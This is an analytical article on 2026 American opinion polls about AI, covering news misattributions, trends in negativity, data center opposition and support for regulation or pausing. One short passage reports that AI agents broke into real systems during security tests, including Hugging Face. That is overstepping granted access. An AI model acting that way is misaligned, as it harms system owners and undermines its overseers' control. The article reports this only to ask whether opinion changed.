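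Such an experiment would need a larger sample than the May poll. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point fall in pessimism from about 50%, the researchers would need roughly 1,570 people in each half, before allowing for weighting. They would also have to word the text carefully, because a plan for sharing profits might reduce pessimism mainly by suggesting that the government has AI under control, rather than through the money itself. Adding a third group, who read about a safety law instead, would help to separate the two effects.

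## How news reports mixed up the findings

News reports on the May poll generally got the 71% figure right but made mistakes about other findings. By 19 May, a week after YouGov published its write-up, one technology site had attributed Quinnipiac University's finding about surprise to YouGov and YouGov's finding about jobs to Quinnipiac. Another had added a claim about who will gain from AI, which YouGov had not asked about in the poll.

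### The reports of 12–19 May

On 12 May YouGov (2026) reported the results of all four questions, with differences by age, party and income. The questionnaire had asked about "the pace at which AI is advancing", which the article changed slightly to "the pace of AI development". The change was harmless in itself, but it made the result sound more like one from Quinnipiac University, which had used the same phrase in March when it asked whether AI was moving faster than people expected. YouGov also cited its own February result on US jobs, which it labeled clearly, but anyone rewriting the article had to avoid confusing the two polls.

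Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (14 May 2026) was an early rewrite that followed YouGov closely and correctly gave 51% as the share who were pessimistic about AI's effects on society. Its one mistake was to describe people with family incomes under $50,000 as "those earning under $50,000". Someone who earns $40,000 and is married to someone earning $80,000 earns under $50,000 but has a family income of $120,000.

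Axios covered the poll in one bullet point on 17 May. It rounded the 71% to "over 70%", kept the figures for Democrats and Republicans, and left out independents and the other three questions. Its main addition was the headline, "An AI hate wave is here". It also cited separate YouGov polling in which negative views of AI had risen from 34% to just over 50% in three years. Axios then reran the item about the 71% in its AI newsletter. The Donut's 18 May news digest, *AI backlash is building across America* (2026), listed the same two findings in the same order. Both outlets credited the 71% to the right poll.

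The confusion began with TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is...*, which combined the YouGov and Quinnipiac polls and often didn't make clear which poll a figure came from. The story must date from 17–19 May, because it cites Axios's "AI hate wave" and an article of 19 May repeats its mistakes.

Çelebi wrote the 19 May article for the technology site Dataconomy. It doesn't mention TechRadar, but it covers the same points in nearly the same order, gives the same wrong percentage and attributes a quotation to the same wrong name. TechRadar is unlikely to have copied from Çelebi, since it correctly attributes several figures that Çelebi misattributes. Çelebi also called Donald Trump a "former President" while he was in office, where TechRadar had "President Trump".

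The table compares the two articles with the original polls.

| Finding | Original source | TechRadar | Çelebi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% say AI is moving too fast | Economist/YouGov, May | YouGov | YouGov |
| 51% say its pace is faster than they expected | Quinnipiac, March | No pollster in the summary, Quinnipiac in the text | YouGov |
| 63% expect fewer US jobs | Economist/YouGov, February | Earlier Economist/YouGov data | Quinnipiac |
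| 35% trust AI | Economist/YouGov, February | Earlier Economist/YouGov data | Quinnipiac |
| 56% of people with family incomes under $50,000 are worried about jobs they rely on | Economist/YouGov, May | 55%, no pollster named | 55%, apparently Quinnipiac |
| 80% would be unwilling to have an AI program as their boss | Quinnipiac, March | No pollster named | Apparently Quinnipiac |

Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said in the university's press release that Americans "are not rejecting AI outright, but they are sending a warning". TechRadar wrongly attributed the quote to Tamilla Triantoro, who is quoted elsewhere in the release, and Çelebi made the same mistake when paraphrasing it. eWeek's *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good* credited Jaiswal correctly.

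### How the 51% changed pollsters

The first of TechRadar's three opening summary points gives the 71% and adds in the same sentence that 51% "say it's faster than they expected". Both numbers are accurate, but a reader would naturally assume they come from one poll, especially under a headline about a "new study". TechRadar says further down that the 51% is from Quinnipiac.

Çelebi's first two paragraphs cover the first two summary points in the same order, which suggests that the error came from the summary. The opening paragraph introduces a YouGov poll and adds that "the poll indicates" 51% find the pace faster than they expected. The line under the headline repeats the figure. The figure came from Quinnipiac, but neither passage credits it. Two paragraphs after the opening, Çelebi does name Quinnipiac, but as the source of YouGov's results.

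A quick check might not have exposed the mistake, because 51% appears several times in the Economist/YouGov toplines. It is the share of AI pessimists and the combined share who are very or somewhat worried about jobs. Outside the AI questions, 51% said Trump was too old to be president and 51% chose "corrupt" as a word that describes him.

The same problem affects the figures that Çelebi moved in the other direction. The 35% in Quinnipiac's press release is the share who are excited about AI, and the 55% is the share who think AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives. TechRadar's wrong figure for lower-income families might have come from that 55%, or from the 55% in YouGov's own article, which is the share of optimists among people who expect shared gains. It could equally be a typing error.

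### Claims that YouGov never measured

TechRadar's second summary point was that low-paid workers are at risk while high earners and technology giants will benefit. The closest finding in YouGov's poll is that people with lower family incomes were more worried about losing a job. But that worry doesn't measure the actual risk, and the poll had no AI question about who would benefit.

Çelebi then wrote that high earners and technology companies "are perceived to benefit more". This made the claim worse, because TechRadar's summary point could be read as the writer's own forecast, but Çelebi presented it as a finding about public opinion. Ipsos' June survey of workers found something similar about business owners and executives, but it came later.

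Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, made a similar point about winners and losers in IntelligentHQ's *The Violent AI Backlash* (2026), according to a summary on the law school's website. His claim that many Americans aren't convinced they will be among the winners is clearly one person's interpretation. The summary is less precise about the poll, saying that 56% of Americans earning under $50,000 "fear" AI will replace jobs their families depend on. YouGov's figure combined people who were "very worried" with those who were "somewhat worried", and someone who is somewhat worried about a thing may still think it unlikely to happen.

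TechRadar also wrote that the report found Americans worried about whether governments, regulators and society could keep up with AI. None of YouGov's four AI questions mentions government or regulation. The closest result is Quinnipiac's, in which 74% thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate the use of AI.

### What The Economist published

YouGov, not *The Economist*, wrote the article about the AI results and published it on its own site. TechRadar's phrase "New Economist data" and Çelebi's "YouGov poll published by The Economist" could both suggest that the magazine reported the findings itself. No separate *Economist* article on the May result has turned up.

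The Economist did run a cover story on opposition to AI in June, *The AI backlash is only getting started* (2026), which an Italian media site listed on 26 June. The title indicates that the magazine expected the opposition to grow, and the subtitle promised advice on dealing with it. The cover showed a robot with a spear through its head, according to Platformer (2026), a technology newsletter.

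*The Economist* does not appear to have used "hate wave" either. Axios used the phrase in a headline about six weeks before the cover story appeared. TechRadar credited Axios in the body of its article, but its summary, under a headline about the YouGov poll, included "'AI hate wave' is emerging" without a source. A reader who saw only the headline and summary could easily have thought the phrase came from YouGov or *The Economist*.

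The Platformer article could also cause confusion, because it cites Gallup's 71% figure on local data centers just after describing the *Economist* cover. It credits Gallup correctly, but a reader who half-remembers a 71% figure from an *Economist* poll could cite the wrong poll.

### From "too fast" to "slow down"

The main reports on the May poll all used "too fast" or "too quickly". Weinstein (2026) posted *Most Americans say AI development is moving too fast* to a privacy mailing list on the same day as Çelebi's article. The post contained only YouGov's headline and link, and a separate remark about "No AI used!" becoming a selling point.

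Headlines about other polls have been less precise. In one Ipsos survey, 66% thought AI development was too fast, and 76% thought people just need to keep up with it. Ipsos reported these results in *Americans think they need to keep up with AI*, a headline that continued "but AI needs to slow down". This presented the 66%'s judgment about AI's speed as a demand that it slow down. At least 42% of respondents must have given both answers, and many of them may have meant that AI is uncomfortably fast and people will have to adapt.

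AURN News, a radio news service, made the opposite change a year earlier. Its article *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reports on an Axios Harris poll of 2,123 adults, in which 77% wanted businesses to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". That is a preference about how companies should work, which people happy with the current pace could share. The wording may also have raised the figure, because it is hard to object to getting something right the first time. A reader who trusted the headline and compared the 77% with YouGov's 71% would conclude that concern about AI's pace had fallen six points in a year, even though the two polls asked about different things.

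### How to check a figure from the poll

The AI questions in the topline document, which YouGov links from its article, are numbers 28 to 31. None of them covers how fast people expect AI to move, who is likely to win, or whether regulators can keep up, which is enough to reject three of the claims in these reports. The two questions that YouGov left out don't change this, since a news site wouldn't have had those results either. Figures for groups, such as TechRadar's 55%, need to be checked against the crosstabs or YouGov's article instead.

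A matching number is weak evidence that a claim came from a particular poll, so it helps to compare the claim with the wording of the question. "Faster than you expected" is almost word for word Quinnipiac's question 19, and it resembles nothing in YouGov's questionnaire. The wording matters even when the pollster is right. "YouGov's 63%" could refer to any of three findings: in February, 63% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs and 63% had used AI, and in July, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly.

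The last way to catch these errors is to check each figure's date and pollster. Neither TechRadar nor Çelebi says when any of the surveys took place, which makes their errors harder to notice. Çelebi attributes the 63% figure to Quinnipiac, but in March 2026 Quinnipiac found that 70% of people expected fewer job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. Comparing the misattributed 63% with Quinnipiac's 2025 result would give a rise of seven points instead of the actual 14.

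## Whether Americans have turned against AI

More Americans view AI negatively than positively, but general opinion moved less in 2026 than talk of a backlash suggests. Most of the rise in concern about AI in Pew Research Center's surveys came between 2022 and 2023. The fastest recent changes were in opposition to local data centers and in the views of adults under 30.

### Axios's case and its evidence

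In "An AI hate wave is here", Axios compared AI to a political candidate who would lose in a landslide. It argued that people fear AI will take their jobs, raise their electricity bills, enrich the wealthy and harm the environment, and that this hostility had begun to slow the industry. Executives at several leading AI labs were surprised by how negative public opinion was. Morgan Stanley analysts described public pushback as an emerging "binding constraint" on data centers.

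Axios's most vivid evidence was the booing of Gloria Caulfield, a Florida real estate executive, when she called AI "the next Industrial Revolution" in a commencement speech. In *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data*, a newsletter's compilation of surveys, Alberto reports similar receptions for other speakers, including Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. But graduates about to look for work don't represent the whole country, and a minority of a crowd can make a lot of noise. Alberto adds that the booing doesn't seem to happen at science and engineering schools.

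Axios also cited a Gallup survey in which only 18% of people aged 14 to 29 felt hopeful about AI. The figure is correct, but the trend is stronger evidence of a turn against AI. Alberto reports that in a year hopefulness had fallen nine points and excitement 14 points, to 22%, while anger had risen nine points, to 31%. A low figure for hope doesn't by itself mean hostility. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), 1,099 adult citizens could pick any number of feelings about AI from a list, and only 23% picked "hopeful". The most common choices were "cautious" (54%) and "concerned" (47%).

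Axios's main evidence of a trend was a rise in negative views of AI from 34% "three years ago" to just over 50%, but the 34% comes from December 2024, 17 months before the article (YouGov, 2025). The share of Americans expecting AI to affect society negatively then rose to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June, so opinion worsened faster than Axios implied. The share had not risen further by early April 2026, when it was 46%. A reading just over 50% in May would be about five points higher than in April, which is within sampling error for two polls of this size.

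The share expecting positive effects had no clear trend over the same period. It was 26% in June 2025, 32% in YouGov's August survey, 26% in January in YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), and 31% in April.

The claim about data centers came from the research service Heatmap Pro, which Axios credited with finding a record number of cancellations in the first quarter of 2026. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that Heatmap Pro counted six projects canceled after local opposition in 2024 and at least 25 in 2025. Fortune (2026) gives more than 20 for the first quarter of 2026, so Axios was right to call that quarter's total a record.

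It is less clear that these cancellations were slowing the industry. Cancellations may have risen partly because companies proposed more data centers. The projects canceled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of power, about 4% of what the research firm BloombergNEF expects American data centers to need in 2035. Fortune's article, published the day after Axios's, described technology companies as speeding up. In Saline, Michigan, residents voted against a $16 billion data center, and construction began weeks later.

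Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports a much larger count for the same quarter, with local opposition blocking or delaying at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion. This figure isn't comparable with Heatmap Pro's because it includes delayed projects, which may still go ahead.

### How negative is opinion?

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) collects surveys from five pollsters, all of which sampled the public at random rather than using opt-in panels. This makes the surveys a good check on YouGov.

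| Survey (2026) | What respondents judged | Positive | Middle answer | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | Good or harm in daily life | 34% | Not offered | 55% |
| Gallup, 4–11 May | Good or harm to society | 9% | 52% | 39% |
| Annenberg, 16 June–19 July | Impact on the US over 10 years | 18% | 35% | 39% |
| Pew, 22–28 June | Excitement or concern about AI in daily life | 9% | 37% | 52% |
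| Ipsos, 9–13 October | Good or bad for society | 42% | Not offered | 57% |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones in every row. The margin was 57% to 42% in the Ipsos survey, while more than half of Gallup's respondents gave neither a positive nor a negative answer.

The positive share ranges from 9% to 42%, varying much more than the negative share, and is lowest where pollsters offered a middle answer. For example, in March YouGov asked whether AI's effects on society would be mostly or entirely positive, mostly or entirely negative, or equally both. 47% of people chose a negative answer, 16% a positive one and 27% the middle one. In early April, the choices were "somewhat" or "very" positive, "somewhat" or "very" negative, or neither. The negative share was almost the same (46%), but the positive share was nearly twice as high (31%). Many people will apparently call AI "somewhat positive"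 but not "mostly positive", which suggests that much of the goodwill toward it is mild.

Opinion also differs by party. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 63% of Democrats and 58% of independents in the October Ipsos survey thought AI was bad for society. Republicans were almost evenly split, with 51% calling it good and 47% bad.

### A rise, a plateau and a return

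Four pollsters have repeated a general question about AI often enough to show a trend. The table gives the negative answer for each.

| Pollster and answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Gallup: more harm than good | — | — | 40% | — | 31% | 39% |
| YouGov: negative effects on society | — | — | — | 34% (Dec.) | 47% (June) | 46% (April) |
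| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | — | — | — | — | 44% | 55% |

Pew's series rose 15 points, and 14 of those came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The overall figure has hardly moved since, and Gallup's figures include a reversal. Both results contradict Alberto's claim that pessimism about AI "has not reversed or plateaued".

In Gallup's polling, attitudes toward AI improved after 2023 and then worsened. Negative views rose eight points between 2025 and 2026, which brought them to one point below their 2023 level. Gallup doesn't establish why attitudes improved and then worsened. Its middle answer may make the results more volatile, since people who see about as much good as harm can move between "equal" and "more harm" after a few months of good or bad news. Pew asks about feelings, and a person can stay more concerned than excited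 about AI while changing their mind about whether it does more harm than good.

The 11-point rise Quinnipiac University found came more from people forming an opinion than from optimists changing their minds. The share expecting more good than harm in daily life fell only from 38% to 34%, while the share without an opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Among those with an opinion, the negative share rose from 54% to 62%. Quinnipiac has only two readings, so they can't show whether 2025 was an unusually good year for AI, as it was in Gallup's series.

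### Younger adults turned, and older adults didn't

Pew's total has been flat since 2023, but two age groups moved in opposite directions. McClain and Park show that the share of under-30s who are more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%. The shares in the other two age groups changed by no more than three points.

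Gallup's figures fit this pattern. In 2023, 30% of under-30s said AI did more harm than good, compared with 40% of all adults. By 2026, the figures were 47% and 39%. If under-30s are about a fifth of adults, the share among adults 30 and over must have fallen from about 42% to 37%, even though it rose during the last year.

These results conflict with the May poll, in which under-30s were the age group most optimistic about AI. Polls also disagree about under-30s' views on data centers. At the end of May, YouGov found that they were the age group most favorable to building one in their community, with 32% in support and 50% opposed. A few weeks later, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that they were the least favorable, with 8% in favor and 70% against.

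Annenberg offered "neither" as an answer, which explains some of the gap. But among under-30s who took a side, supporters made up 39% in YouGov's poll and 10% in Annenberg's, a difference far too large to be sampling error. False respondents, who often claim to be young and answer positively, are a plausible cause. In the October Ipsos survey, which used a randomly recruited panel, 65% of under-30s called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over. The May poll's finding that young adults are the most hopeful about AI is therefore doubtful.

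### The same people, four months apart

When a pollster interviews new people each time, part of any change in the results comes from differences between the samples. Annenberg largely avoided this by interviewing 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,241 of the same people again in June and July.

Respondents' views of AI's impact on the country barely changed. Annenberg compared each person's answers over time and found that the share expecting a negative impact fell by an average of 1.4 points, with a margin of error from a 5.1-point fall to a 2.3-point rise. That rules out a large shift against AI during the months when Axios was describing a wave of opposition.

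Many people's answers changed between the two rounds, but the changes mostly canceled out in the average. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else.

Among people surveyed both times, opposition to building data centers locally rose by 12.5 points, with a margin of error from 9.0 to 16.1. In the full samples, it rose from 49% to 61%. All of the increase came from strong opposition, which rose from 31% to 44%, while milder opposition fell from 18% to 16%. Opposition rose more among Republicans, from 39% to 54%, than among Democrats.

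### Opposition to data centers isn't the same as opposition to AI

Other pollsters also found large majorities against local data centers. At the end of May, YouGov found 60% of all adult citizens opposed and 24% in favor. Fortune (2026) reports a June poll by Heatmap Pro in which seven in ten Americans were opposed, and Gallup's spring survey found 71% opposed.

Opinion was quite different a year or two earlier. Alberto cites a Change Research survey of registered voters in which supporters of local data center construction outnumbered opponents by 51% to 26% in March 2025. By April 2026 opponents led by 65% to about 25%. In Virginia, which has long experience of the industry, the share of voters comfortable with a data center nearby fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in 2026, according to a *Washington Post* poll also cited by Alberto.

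But many opponents of data centers object to the buildings rather than to AI. When Quinnipiac gave opponents three possible reasons, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise, all of which can also worry people who use chatbots every day.

In Annenberg's summer figures, 29% of people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it at all. Yet 60% of the heavy users opposed a local data center, almost as many as the 64% of non-users. These figures suggest that people's use of AI is closely associated with their opinion of the technology but only weakly with whether they want a data center nearby.

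Some of the opposition extends to data centers far from people's homes. In YouGov's poll, 48% thought new data centers were bad for the country and 22% thought they were good. About two-thirds of respondents to the October Ipsos survey opposed building more anywhere in the United States. Rising electricity prices could also explain this, since they affect people who live far from any data center.

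### Evidence of favorable views

Americans used AI more even as their opinion of it worsened. YouGov found that 51% used AI tools at least occasionally in March 2024, 59% in December 2024 and 65% in April 2026. The share using them at least weekly rose from 32% in June 2025 to 37%. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) also describes growing use at work and at home. In *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*, Landymore (2026) contrasts Pew's negative results with its record figures for use.

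The Annenberg survey is an exception. Between its two rounds, the share who said they hadn't used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and daily or almost daily use fell from 22% to 16%. Two readings aren't enough to tell whether this is a pause or the start of a larger decline.

Rising use is only moderate evidence of approval, since some people use AI because their employer expects it or a company built it into a product they already had. Regular users do like AI more, but that may be why they use it. In YouGov's March poll, 39% of regular users expected AI to have positive effects on society and 26% expected negative ones, while about 60% of people who had never used it expected negative effects. In the survey of young people that Axios cited, even daily users' excitement had dropped 18 points in a year.

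Views also depend heavily on what AI is used for. Annenberg asked about AI's likely impact in 13 areas, some in spring and some in summer. For medical research, 57% expected a positive impact and 16% a negative one. For privacy and data security, 6% expected a positive impact and 69% a negative one. The optimism about medical research suggests that many Americans don't reject AI altogether. At the end of May, 61% agreed with a statement adapted from Pope Leo XIV that people can embrace AI to relieve suffering if they don't give up their capacity for relationship and love.

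People are often less negative about AI's effects on themselves than on society. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 37% expected AI to affect them personally in positive ways and 35% in negative ways. In its early April survey, the figures were 31% and 28%. In October, 50% told Ipsos that AI was good for them and 49% that it was bad. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News survey in which half of voters thought AI was a good thing in day-to-day life but only 37% thought it was good for society.

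Two other pollsters got a worse result for AI. Quinnipiac found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives, and Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) reports that negative expectations outnumber positive ones even for personal effects. The results may differ because Ipsos and Fox asked whether AI *is* good, while Quinnipiac and Pew asked about its future effects. People may be content with today's chatbots but wary of what comes next. However, YouGov also asked about the future, so this can't be the whole explanation.

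Even in their own lives, people rate AI's effects less favorably than those of older technologies. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (February 2026), 12% said AI's effects on their own lives had been very positive, compared with 24% for television and 36% for the internet. The comparison is a little unfair to AI, since people have had decades to find good uses for television and the internet.

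The last piece of favorable evidence is weaker than it looks, because a person can reject the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone and still think the danger is serious. Half of Americans rejected that claim, and 22% accepted it. When Quinnipiac asked in September how concerned people were that future AI could *potentially* threaten human survival, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, according to Roser. Roser concludes that 73% believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That is a reasonable reading, although the question measured how concerned people were, not how likely they thought the danger was.

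### Opinion in other countries

Axios acknowledged that people elsewhere were more positive. It cited Stanford University figures in which the share of people worldwide who expect AI to do more good than harm rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. In the United States, YouGov found that negative expectations rose in the first half of 2025, so American opinion seems to have moved against the global trend.

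But a global average can hide large differences between countries, and it doesn't show whether Americans are unusual among people in similarly rich countries. Alberto writes that Americans are turning against AI more than people in any other country, but all the polls in the compilation are American.

### Did the summer's security incidents change opinion?

In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR described the incident in August. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests.

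Four of Roser's five surveys were conducted mostly or entirely before this news. The exception is the Ipsos survey from October, in which 57% called AI bad for society. That is close to Quinnipiac's 55% from March, and neither pollster offered a middle answer. Because Ipsos asked about society and Quinnipiac about daily life, the comparison can't rule out a change of several points, but it gives no sign of a dramatic one. The share saying AI was moving too fast was also no higher in late September than in May.

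The incidents may have had more effect on particular fears. In the Ipsos survey, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% who saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, which had been the dominant public worry about AI. But people already feared hacking before the summer, and a single survey can't show that this fear grew.

The best evidence that the break-ins had an effect is the headline on YouGov's poll of 18–21 September, in which YouGov described concerns as "rising quickly". Even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to the break-ins, because there was other AI news at the same time. Technology leaders were warning about AI and calling for a slowdown, and President Trump dismissed such warnings as a hoax before meeting several of those leaders at the White House on 29 September.

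Annenberg could measure the effect by interviewing its panel again, since it has those people's answers from just before most of the news. That would be a much better test than comparing Quinnipiac's 73% on human survival with the 43% who told YouGov in June 2025 that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. That comparison would be misleading because the pollsters and the wording were different, and people can more easily say they are concerned about a potential threat than about extinction. In October, 33% told Ipsos that there was a high risk of human extinction from AI.

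### Is "hate" the right word?

Axios wasn't the first to use such strong language. *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* (Angelo, 2026) covered a March NBC News poll. According to Alberto, 57% of registered voters in that poll thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and 34% thought the reverse. Thinking AI is too risky is a much milder view than hating it.

The most extreme answers give a rough upper limit on how many people hate AI. In October, 17% said AI was extremely bad for society and 15% said it was extremely bad for them personally. In April, 24% expected very negative effects on society, but only 11% expected them in their own lives. Even these people may just be frightened or pessimistic. Anger is closer to hatred, and in the Gallup survey of young people, 31% said they felt angry about AI. "Hate" is therefore a poor description of most Americans' views,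 though it may fit those of a sizable minority. Few people feel as strongly in favor of AI, with only 2% calling it extremely good for society.

"Turned against" is also misleading if it implies that Americans used to be enthusiastic. In Pew's first survey, in 2021, people more concerned than excited about AI already outnumbered the more excited two to one. By 2026 the ratio was more than five to one, because concern had grown and excitement had halved, from 18% to 9%. The phrase better describes opinion of data centers, since about half of voters supported having one nearby as recently as March 2025.

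## Whether people who say "too fast" want AI slowed or regulated

The May poll asked about AI's speed and proposed no policy, so someone who answered "too fast" might have wanted a new law, more patience from AI companies, or nothing in particular. In other polls that did ask about policy, most Americans in 2026 wanted more rules for AI, and in September about three-quarters wanted companies to slow down or stop. Fewer than a third chose stopping when slowing down was also an option.

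### From "too fast" to a policy

More rules would not necessarily slow AI. For example, a law requiring companies to publish their safety tests might leave the pace unchanged. A slowdown means development continues at a lower speed, a pause stops it until companies or regulators meet some condition, and a ban stops it with no end date. A person can support the mildest of these policies and oppose the rest.

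People can also want rules without objecting to the pace. In Politico's April poll, 44% said AI was developing too quickly, but nearly two-thirds supported strict regulation or broader guidelines, according to BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated*. So at least a fifth of respondents must have wanted some regulation without saying AI was developing too quickly.

Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked whether people thought the government's regulation of AI was sufficient. In March 2026, 74% said it was not and 13% said it was, compared with 69% and 15% a year earlier. People who think the government already regulates AI too much had no good answer to choose.

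In the spring round of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said about the right amount and 8% said too much (*AI Topline*, 2026). The share saying "too little" was 77% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans, a wider gap than the May poll found on AI's pace. People who expected AI's impact to be very negative were especially likely to say "too little", at 83%.

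In a YouGov survey five weeks before the May poll, 48% of respondents wanted AI to be much more regulated and 27% wanted it somewhat more regulated (YouGov, 2026). In a Fox News poll later in May, 40% of voters considered it extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation, and 37% considered it very urgent.

Eight in ten adults in AP-NORC's September poll gave high importance to human control of AI, a goal that a government could pursue through any of the four policies or through better engineering. AP-NORC had people rate each goal separately, so they never had to choose between them. About half gave the same high rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China, Ortutay and Sanders report.

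### How many want AI slowed or stopped?

A Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September came closest to asking whether people want a slowdown. It gave adults four options for what AI companies in the United States should do. Of those adults, 47% chose slowing down, and another 30% said companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety. The other 23% chose one of the remaining options or gave no answer. Earlier that month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* had also reported, as its headline finding, that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

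Quinnipiac didn't ask in that poll whether AI is moving too fast, but AP-NORC did in the last week of September, and 64% said it was. If both polls are accurate, at least 41% of adults must both say "too fast" and want companies to slow down or stop, because the two shares (64% and 77%) add up to 141%. That 41% is about two-thirds of the people who say "too fast". The table shows the same calculation for two other answers from Quinnipiac's poll.

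| Policy | Share of all adults | Lowest possible share of those who say "too fast" | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% | 78% | 100% |
| Slow down or stop | 77% | 64% | 100% |
| Stop until safety can be evaluated | 30% | 0% | 47% |

Most people who say "too fast" therefore want AI companies to slow down, and this would still be true if both polls' figures were three points too high. Fewer than half want the companies to stop.

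More people wanted AI companies to slow down or stop than thought AI was moving too fast, perhaps because some find the current pace acceptable but still think companies should wait for safety checks. Quinnipiac's poll also covered threats to human survival and harm from AI agents. If those questions came first, as they do in its press release, they could have made people more cautious. One of Quinnipiac's answer options also included a reason for stopping, whereas AP-NORC's pace question included no reasons.

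### Support for a pause depends on the alternative

Support looks much higher when a pollster asks only about a pause. In September, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, with support at 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans.

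That result is compatible with Quinnipiac's 30%. Voters who most wanted a slowdown could choose it in Quinnipiac's poll, but in the other poll they had to support or oppose the whole bill, and support would be the closer answer for many of them. The question also combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so the 68% doesn't measure support for either one alone. Sanders and Casar had announced the bill only the week before and hadn't yet introduced it, so most respondents probably knew little more about it than the pollster told them.

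The AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, tested several policies against one another. For AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it asked 1,007 likely voters in June to choose between pairs of policies:

| Choice | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% |
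| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

Only 21% of voters preferred a ban to safety standards, so a ban was a second choice for most of the others in the last row's 63%. The institute's summary calls the ban "outright" in one place and "temporary" in another, which may explain a little of the difference between the two figures.

In two other questions, the institute described a ban on a local data center in the same words and changed only the alternative. When the alternative was letting a company build it under no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters chose the ban. When the alternative was a data center with safeguards, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the safeguards. The institute appears to have asked the same people both questions instead of randomly splitting them into two groups, so some may have adjusted their second answer to fit their first. Still, the 19-point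 fall is strong evidence that many people who back a ban would accept something milder.

### Where the 97% comes from

A Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness, found that 97% of Americans want AI regulated. An automated citation check at Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals* (2026) dates the interviews to 25 April–5 May 2025, a year before the Economist/YouGov poll.

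According to Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 97% "agree that AI safety and security should be subject to rules and regulations". That is Gallup's summary of the result, and its article doesn't print the question itself. The article does describe three answers about who should write the rules:

- the US government (54%)
- companies working together on a shared set (53%)
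- each company for itself (16%)

These add up to 123%, so people could choose more than one. The 97% is probably everyone who chose at least one. If so, it includes people who would let each company write its own rules, and about 43% of adults who agreed that there should be rules but didn't choose the government to make them. "97% want AI regulated" is therefore misleading if it means regulation by law.

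A statement this broad is hard to reject. It doesn't specify a rule, so people can imagine one they like, and it doesn't mention any drawbacks. To disagree, someone would have to think that AI safety needs no rules at all, even voluntary ones. Even a restaurant owner who dislikes health inspectors would agree that kitchens should have hygiene rules.

More specific proposals get slightly less support. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports that 89% of adults would require companies to disclose safety-test results, 89% would require an independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky system.

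Gallup got a more useful result from a question that included a tradeoff. It asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. People chose the rules by 80% to 9%, with 11% unsure. But "maintain" suggests the rules already exist, and people are often reluctant to give up an existing protection. Vigers and Lall also note that the survey didn't explore which rules people had in mind.

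Gallup repeated the survey with 3,152 adults in June 2026 (*SCSP American Priorities for AI*, 2026). The report's summary covers AI use, trust and job training but does not update the 97% figure.

### Does support survive when a question mentions China?

Opponents of regulation often argue that strict rules would let China win the AI race. Several pollsters have presented that argument to respondents, and most still chose caution.

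*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach that manages risks, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. A careful approach is not necessarily a slow one, although the headline equates the two. The wording probably helped the first option, since few people like to think of themselves as careless.

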